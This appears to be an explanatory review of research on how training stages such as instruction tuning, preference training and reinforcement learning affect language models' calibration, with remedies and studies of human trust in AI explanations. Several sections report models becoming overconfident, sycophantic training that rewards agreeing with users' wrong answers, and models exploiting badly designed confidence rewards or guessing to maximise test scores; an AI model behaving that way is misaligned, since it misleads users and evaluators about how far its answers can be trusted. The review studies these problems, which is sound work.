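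Language models' initial training uses the same loss, yet it usually leaves them fairly well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss on new text, and training should find such an easy improvement. This argument applies only if the training loss is close to the loss on new text, which was not true of a network that was trained on the same photographs hundreds of times.

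The researchers tested the idea by sampling 50 answers to each question and measuring how often the answers agreed. Nearly all the base models, which had only their initial training, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many of the models with further training were not, and these were typically overconfident.

### From base model to assistant

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. They also tested the tuned versions with and without the chat format, which marks who wrote each message. These are averages of their published results, using token-based confidence:

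| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. The Brier score also got worse, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

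The effect of tuning varied widely between models. Without the chat format, tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B's ECE only from 0.057 to 0.080, but raised Gemma 3 4B's from 0.062 to 0.384. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of its answers wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, which suggests that it was nearly certain of almost everything. Developers use different methods for instruction tuning, often combining example answers with preference training, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage made calibration worse.

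Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, either in the model's message or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's message, depending on how the researchers measured it. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

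The extra confidence was groundless, because the researchers went through all four options in turn and the models hadn't chosen any of them. In normal use, some extra confidence might be reasonable, since a model's choice of an answer is some evidence for it. But the probabilities assigned to four competing options should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the models' own answers, the totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. The totals were lower, but still above 100%, when the options appeared as the user's answers.

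The researchers suggest a simple remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. On the multiple-choice test, anything that lowered confidence was likely to help, because three out of four proposed answers were wrong. However, the remedy also improved calibration on open-ended questions, including mathematics problems.

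### From one epoch to the next

To isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks six models as they train on translation, questions about a passage and school mathematics. Their confidence, measured as average token probability, tended to rise with each epoch, whether or not the answers improved. For BART, a small older model, confidence typically rose on 63% of mathematics answers from one epoch to the next, but only 1.6% of answers both gained confidence and improved.

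In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it wrongly answered that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a score of 0.70. One possible reason is that fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles the training examples, whether or not that text is true.

The researchers also measured confidence by randomly switching off parts of each network and recording how much its answers varied. This measure seemed to move the other way, with models more often losing confidence while their answers improved. Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, fine-tuning made confidence worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 and better in 104. This ranking tests discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration.

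The even split may come partly from a scoring error. Average token probability and average token entropy, which is high when a model is unsure, changed by almost exactly opposite amounts. For BART's answers about passages, the changes were +0.626 and −0.638. This would happen if the researchers had counted high entropy as high confidence. The second measure also rises when a model is less sure, so the same mistake could make a rise in confidence look like a fall. Measured by average token probability alone, discrimination improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, so confidence can become more informative even as it rises.

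Fine-tuning can also damage a model's answers on other subjects. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on questions about these authors from 53.5% to 83.5%. But its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 13.9 points, and the Brier score of its stated confidence on that test worsened by 0.147.

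Their alternative varies the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. It takes smaller steps when the loss is high:

learning rate = constant / √loss

The model learned the new facts almost as well (83.3%), and its accuracy on the misconceptions test fell by only 2.6 points. The Brier score still worsened by 0.091.

These Brier scores reflect lost accuracy as well as lost calibration. If the model had been 90% confident in every answer before and after training, the 13.9-point fall in accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning would by itself have worsened the score by 0.111, and the 2.6-point fall from the gentler method would have worsened it by 0.021. Lost accuracy would then account for most of the worsening from ordinary fine-tuning but less than a quarter of it from the gentler method. The gentler method may therefore have preserved the model's knowledge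 much better than its calibration.

### When the reward favours confident answers

Preference training can raise confidence more directly. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If "It's definitely Sydney" scores higher than "I think it's Sydney" whether or not Sydney is right, the main model gets higher scores by always sounding certain.

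A reward can also make a model too consistent without favouring confident wording. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A calibrated base model would give A in about 60% of its samples. If right answers get a higher reward, a model trained only to maximise average reward does best by giving A every time. Its samples then all agree, but A is still only 60% likely to be right.

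OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training and much less so after its later training, which included RLHF. As in Oskamp's experiment, calibration got worse while accuracy barely changed. The model's average score on a set of exams was 73.7% before the later training and 74.0% after it.

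Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in the reward models. They added a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models also gave mostly high confidence scores after preference training, whereas their earlier versions gave a wider range.

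The researchers tried two remedies. One retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence with good answers and low confidence with bad ones. On school mathematics, this reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If r is 1 point above average, stating 100% confidence adds a point to the reward and stating 0% subtracts one. If r is 1 point below average, the effects reverse.

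This remedy also improved calibration, but the formula isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model does best by stating 100% confidence whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0% otherwise. The reward model may also score a wrong answer highly.

Later work mostly supports the finding that preference training harms calibration. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base version or the version with only supervised fine-tuning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even leading reward models favour the phrasing of particular model families regardless of quality. This shows that reward models can still reward style over substance, though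 favouring a model family's phrasing is not the same as favouring confident wording.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence from Qwen3. At every size tested, the fully trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions on all three measures of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for ECE in two Qwen3 models. Differences in prompts or confidence measures might explain the conflict, since both can greatly change the results.

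Developers could help settle this question by publishing calibration results for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Some preference training makes models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such training also harms calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, a penalty of one point for contradicting it, and a bonus of up to half a point for confident language. Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions.

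Expected calibration error was 0.103 after the training, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version fine-tuned on correct answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and 0.41), so the paper doesn't show that calibration collapsed, despite its title.

The result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless either. The training was short, and the model may have been resistant to it, since before training it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The training also rewarded confident wording in reply to a user's wrong answer, while Sahoo measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions without a planted answer. The model could have learned to sound more certain without those probabilities changing.

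### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence in a finished model. It divides all the model's scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for option i, and the sum covers all the options. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T of 1 leaves them unchanged. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on questions the model didn't train on. In the last row of the table of score gaps, the model is 98% confident and 75% accurate. A T of about 3.6 would lower its confidence to 75%.

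Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of their photograph classifier from 0.127 to 0.010. Its accuracy stayed the same, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which option scores highest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes the method as the simplest and most effective correction of its kind.

The same property means temperature scaling can't improve discrimination when there are two options. Suppose a model is 98% confident in a wrong answer and 88% confident in a right one. With a T of 3.6, these become 75% and 64%, but the wrong answer still has the higher confidence. Every pair of answers keeps its order, so AUROC stays the same. With more than two options, the order of some answers can change, because confidence then depends on all the scores. But T is the same for every question, so it contains no information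 about which answers are wrong.

A single T also suits only questions like those used to choose it. Calibration training for people has a similar weakness.

Temperature scaling also works on models with preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it reduced the calibration error of two DPO models, though further fine-tuning designed for calibration reduced it more. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. It uses a base model's confidence to correct that of a fully trained model. With a small Gemma model as the base model, this cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070.

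Sahoo used matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that combines the scores of different options and can therefore change the model's answers. Afterwards, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the version trained on correct answers. Sahoo attributes the difference to lasting damage from the sycophantic reward, but the evidence for this is weak because the original model's ECE was 0.060 after the same correction.

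### Is more training like more information?

A second pass through the same examples, like a reworded copy of a document, adds no new information but can make a model more confident. Oskamp's judges drew their own conclusions from the file, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards confidence by penalising it whenever it is less than certain of an example's answer.

The students in Fischhoff and Slovic's handwriting study are a closer human parallel to fine-tuned models, since they also learned from solved examples. They did not become overconfident, but they studied the examples only briefly, and nobody pushed them to be certain about those examples.

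Preference training fits the comparison less well, because a rater's choice between two phrasings may reflect only what the rater likes to read and contain no information about the question. Developers can also change what they reward, for example by rewarding accurate confidence, although *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models can exploit badly designed rewards of this kind.

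*Confident in a Confidence Score* partly separates the effect of new examples from that of additional training by fixing the number of training steps in one comparison. When models received more examples and so trained for more steps, discrimination differed significantly in 31 of the 216 combinations. When the number of steps stayed at 2,500 and only the number of examples varied, it differed significantly in 13. Some of the effect of a larger training set may therefore come from the extra steps rather than the new examples.

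## What does reinforcement learning on checkable answers do to confidence?

Preference training can make a model sound too sure because people like confident answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human rater with a program that checks each answer, usually to a mathematics or coding problem. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on how confident it sounds, so it doesn't train the model to match its confidence to its accuracy.

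### One training step

In the most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, say eight. The program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An answer's text becomes more likely next time if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer still has an advantage of +0.38, and the wrong one has −2.65. The advantages are zero, and stop changing the answers' probabilities, only when all eight answers receive the same reward.

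Ma and colleagues argue that this reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response, but their proof shows that spreading the probability over several correct responses scores just as well. Training still tends to concentrate the probability further, because a response that the model already writes frequently will appear in more groups and receive more reinforcement.

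As with supervised fine-tuning, the model can be wrongly confident on new questions that resemble the training ones. Suppose training has made a model almost certain that five books can stand on a shelf in 48 orders if two particular books must be next to each other. A new question asks how many orders keep those two books apart, and the right answer is 72. Most of the words are the same, and the model's internal scores tend to change gradually as the wording changes, so it may answer 48 with almost the same certainty.

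### Better at mathematics, worse at spotting mistakes

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Unlike Oskamp's judges, who became more confident without learning much, the model learned a lot. But its average confidence also rose, to above 98%, and its calibration error among overconfident answers rose to 0.362.

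The evidence that confidence outran accuracy is weaker than it looks from these figures. Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The reported overconfidence error is larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the published formula because the overconfidence error is part of the ECE, so the researchers probably used a different formula. The reported confidence of 98% is also too high. With an accuracy of 60.4% and an ECE of 0.248, the trained model's average confidence on these tests was at most about 85%, so the researchers probably calculated the 98% in a different way.

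However, confidence became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC of token-based confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749. For stated confidence it fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which is little better than chance.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found an even more extreme case in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They often removed one or both of the passages, so the model had good reason to be unsure. RLVR raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the scores it would get by giving 100% confidence to every answer.

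### Why discrimination can get worse

GRPO gives every right answer in a group the same advantage, however confident the model already was in it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, show that this amounts to widening the average gap between right and wrong answers in log-probability per token. A wider average gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose the right answer is ahead by 0.5 in one pair of answers and behind by 0.1 in another. If training changes these gaps to 0.9 ahead and 0.2 behind, the average gap grows from 0.2 to 0.35, but the wrong answer still ranks higher in the second pair.

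Their method, CAPO, gives more weight to the pairs that the model ranks wrongly:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(gap/τ))

Here the gap is positive when the right answer is ahead, and τ controls how sharply the weight changes. With τ at 0.5, a pair where the wrong answer is ahead by 1 has a weight of 0.88, about seven times that of a pair where the right answer is ahead by 1. CAPO also ignores right answers to which the original model assigns a very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses. It ignores wrong answers with a very high probability too, since these may contain only a small slip.

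On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.79 when trained with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 0.78 and 0.63. Accuracy with CAPO was similar or better. This AUROC compares attempts at the same question, so it measures whether confidence can be used to pick the best attempt, not whether it can be used to identify questions the model can't answer. When the researchers used confidence to choose among the larger model's attempts at two years of AIME problems, accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of about three problems out of 60. They did not measure ECE, because their confidence measure isn't meant to be read as a probability of being right.

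### Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence, q. The reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two levels of confidence show how it works:

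| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if the answer is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |

Without the first c, a model could avoid the penalty completely by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With it, a model whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being right gets an average reward of p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, therefore gets 0.36 on average, compared with 0 for the answer certain to be wrong.

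Damani and colleagues prove that the best response under this reward is the answer most likely to be right, with accurate confidence. The proof doesn't cover every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, the same honest attempt would earn about −0.07 on average, so the deliberate mistake would be the better choice.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with calibration rewards (RLCR) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, was 0.69 rather than 0.50, and its accuracy was 62.1% rather than 63.0%. Changing the reward reduced ECE more than adding an analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the RLVR model for that analysis reduced its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without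 it.

The benefit of RLCR partly carried over to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy would still mislead anyone who relied on the model's confidence. The model could also be highly confident in several answers that contradicted each other.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

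Ma and colleagues think a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals conflict. Suppose a model has two methods for solving a problem. The first is right 80% of the time and leaves the model 95% confident. The second is right 40% of the time and leaves it 75% confident. If the model uses each method half the time, it is right 60% of the time and 85% confident on average. Training for accuracy favours the first method, which raises average confidence. Training to bring average confidence down towards 60% favours the second, which lowers accuracy.

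Their proof assumes that the model is already overconfident and that its more confident responses are right more often. It also treats accuracy as a fixed target in deriving how to improve calibration, and the conflict depends on this. In the example, switching entirely to the better method raises accuracy by 20 points and confidence by only 10, so overconfidence shrinks from 25 points to 15. In general, moving probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by the full amount moved, but raises average confidence only by that amount multiplied by the difference in confidence between them.

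A more practical reason to separate the rewards is that RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so a badly stated confidence can count against good reasoning. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, but the model gives 95% confidence for three and 20% for the fourth. The first three each get a reward of about 1.00 and the fourth gets 0.36, for an average of about 0.84. Because the fourth is below average, training makes all of its text less likely, including the correct reasoning.

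The method that Ma and colleagues propose, DCPO, rewards the reasoning only for a correct answer and the confidence statement only for its distance from a target:

confidence reward = −|q − target|

The target is halfway between the share of the group's answers that were right and the result of the individual answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If six of eight answers are right, the target is 87.5% for the right ones and 37.5% for the wrong ones. Using the group's share makes the target less noisy, and including the individual result trains the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

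This reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the distance instead of the squared distance. A model that couldn't tell which of the eight answers were right would earn the most reward by stating 87.5% confidence in each, though only 75% are right.

DCPO still worked well in practice. Across the five mathematics tests, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after DCPO. GRPO alone reduced it to 0.372, mostly because accuracy rose, so the fairer comparison is between 0.372 and 0.128. RLCR came close, at 0.139. DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was its accuracy, 60.8% against 56.5%. Ma and colleagues also ran a test that is better evidence for separating the two rewards than the proof is. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

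### Confidence stuck on a few high numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" gets little chance to learn when "30%" would be right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before training. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted between a few high numbers until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower. People trained in calibration had a similar weakness when questions became harder.

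Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 answers to each question, attach a target like DCPO's to each answer, and train on equal numbers of answers at each confidence level. The model learns to state low confidence in wrong answers, but it learns to copy reasoning only from right ones. Across 16 tests, this improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

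*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's confidence by the relative probability of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, rather than by a number the model writes. This measure can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without waiting for the model to write a better number. When training the answers, the method also gives more weight to surprising results, such as a confident mistake. In the paper's tests on mathematics and code, it had the best accuracy and calibration.

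Fan and colleagues also found that stated confidence settled on a few values after training with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO. Ma and colleagues had described DCPO's confidence as balanced and continuous, so that result may depend on the task or training details.

### Repairing confidence afterwards

Another option is to correct the model's confidence after reinforcement learning has distorted it. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on seven tasks, including trivia and school mathematics. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

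Supervised fine-tuning reduced average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, and raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%. The researchers also trained the same starting model on the same data with GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO). They say that both made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO. AUROC barely changed with GRPO (0.809) and fell to 0.785 with DPO.

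This result may not contradict the finding that supervised fine-tuning makes models overconfident, because Xie and colleagues also trained the model to judge its own answers. If some of those answers are wrong, always saying "Yes" with near-certainty no longer gives the lowest loss, because each wrong answer adds a large penalty. They tested the model on the same seven tasks they trained it on, so the results don't show whether the repair would carry over to other subjects.

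The source of the training text had a large effect on accuracy. The model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the researchers trained it on the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, but rose to 94.6% when they trained it on its own correct solutions instead.

Better calibration also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to search for documents. The model looked up a trivia question only if its confidence was below a set threshold. Raising that threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the original model looked up from 25% to just 31%, because its confidence was usually close to 0% or 100%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. With a threshold of 70%, the fine-tuned model looked up 58% of the questions and gained 95% of the accuracy it would have gained by looking up all of them.

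### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Each pair of figures below shows the result without the remedy, then with it. The tests on HotpotQA and mathematics come from Damani and colleagues, the tests on code (averaged here over three sets of problems) from Ma and colleagues, and the test of later fine-tuning from Xie and colleagues.

| Remedy and tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
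| RLCR, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| RLCR, code | 51.4% → 48.2% | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.77 → 0.84 |
| DCPO, code | 51.4% → 51.5% | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.85 |
| Later fine-tuning, seven tasks | 78.2% → 82.0% | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

All of these remedies improved calibration and discrimination, but findings differ on how much RLCR reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues found reductions of 3.2 points on code and 3.9 on mathematics, where accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 60.4% with GRPO.

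Much of the mathematics gap may come from asking for a stated confidence. When Ma and colleagues asked the GRPO model to state its confidence along with its answer, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR's. But GRPO had not trained that model to give both, and DCPO's model reached 60.8% while stating its confidence. RLCR also did worse than GRPO with the larger Qwen3-14B, by about 4.5 points on average.

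The proof by Damani and colleagues doesn't rule out such losses. It establishes which responses earn the highest reward, but a real training run may stop long before the model learns to produce them. Ma and colleagues trained for only about 120 steps.

A calibration method can also reduce accuracy on subjects outside its training. Damani and colleagues tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, using analyses of uncertainty written by another model. On other subjects, the added step reduced ECE from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

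Results from DCPO and CAPO suggest that a loss of accuracy is avoidable, at least on mathematics and code. Two papers from October 2026 also suggest this. *RL-ARC* (2026) also rewards accurate confidence in the reasoning, to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains on the gap between a model's prediction of its own success and the actual result, and reports gains in both performance and calibration, including on a task with several turns. But in most of these comparisons, researchers tested their own method against their own versions of rival methods. The models with published figures here had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

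### Tests that reward guessing

A well-calibrated model may score lower than an overconfident one on a standard test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a flawed answer under its scoring guide.

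Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly trains a model to guess when a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If the model answers a question eight times, and one answer is a lucky guess, one is "I don't know" and six are wrong, normalizing the scores within the group gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65. "I don't know" gets −0.38, the same as each wrong answer.

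Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3).

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 8 right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for mistakes, the guessing model scores 68 and the abstaining model scores 60. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake loses three points, so the guessing model's 32 mistakes reduce its score to −28, while the abstaining model still scores 60.

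They want to add these penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of false claims would do little if all the other tests still rewarded guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest publishing a calibration score next to every accuracy score, and note that developers could do this as well as add the penalties.

The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of today's overconfidence that scoring causes. A stated threshold helps only if a model can apply it. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined to answer questions on which they had reported very high confidence.

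## Do explanations make human evaluators surer without making them better?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no automatic check. People have to decide whether to believe the answer, often using only what the model wrote. Chatbots usually add an explanation, which looks like evidence that the answer is right, but a model can also write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

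An evaluator, meaning anyone who judges an AI system's output, has to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Suppose Clara judges 100 answers, of which 50 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 30 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, so 55 of her judgments are correct (30 acceptances and 25 rejections). With explanations, she accepts 35 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. She accepts ten more answers but still makes 55 correct judgments (35 acceptances and 20 rejections).

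If the AI were right 90 times out of 100, the same explanations would seem to help. She would accept 70% of its right answers instead of 60%, and 60% of its wrong answers instead of 50%, so her correct judgments would rise from 59 to 67. But she would have made 90 correct judgments by accepting every answer. A study that uses a very accurate AI can therefore make explanations look more useful than they are.

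Researchers measure false trust, which means accepting wrong AI answers, either as the share of wrong answers that a person accepts or as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the first example, Clara's false trust rises from 50% to 60% on the first measure but hardly changes on the second (45% and 46%).

An evaluator's confidence can mean her confidence in the AI's answer or in her own verdict on that answer. If she thinks the answer has a 10% chance of being right, she is 90% confident in her verdict that it is wrong. An explanation that raises her estimate from 10% to 40% makes her more confident in the answer but lowers her confidence in her verdict to 60%.

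### Exam problems that most people couldn't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model. Four were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

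The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgments |
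|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that both kinds of explanation were "persuasive but not informative" because they led people to accept answers whether or not they were right. They also say that both kinds increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that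 were wrong, but by that measure false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

Many of these differences may be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for them, and each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two groups is weak evidence. It is clearer that the task was hard for every group, since even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

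The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which fits what Koriat and colleagues found when they asked people for reasons against their own answers. It also accepted more right answers than the answer-only group and rejected more wrong ones. The group with summaries did both too, by smaller amounts, although Palod and colleagues say that only the group that saw both sides did.

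The arguments against an answer didn't have to identify a real mistake. In one example, R1's answer was right, and the other model listed possible errors, such as mishandling a substitution. Generic doubts like these could make people reject right answers as well, although they don't seem to have done so in this experiment.

Explanations seem to have helped only when people didn't already know the answer. When participants said they might solve a problem given more time, 47.4% of their judgments were correct with the answer alone, 61.7% with the full reasoning and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. When they said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 46.7%, 58.9% and 56.7%. When they said they knew the answer immediately, which happened much less often, their judgments were most accurate with the answer alone, at 80.0%.

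### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The acceptance rates in this table are calculated from the paper's published figures:

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted when helpful | Wrong answers accepted when not | Correct judgments when helpful | Correct judgments when not |
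|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 84% | 22% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.0% | 71% | 18% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Argument for | 83.0% | 60% | 50% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 45% | 50% | 64.0% | 50.9% |

People accepted 84% of R1's wrong answers when they found its full reasoning helpful, compared with 22% when they didn't. The pattern was similar with summaries, weaker with one-sided arguments, and slightly reversed with arguments on both sides.

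People also accepted more right answers when they found the explanation helpful, so their judgments weren't always worse overall. They were clearly worse only when the explanation was the full reasoning. With either kind of argument, people judged more accurately when they found it helpful.

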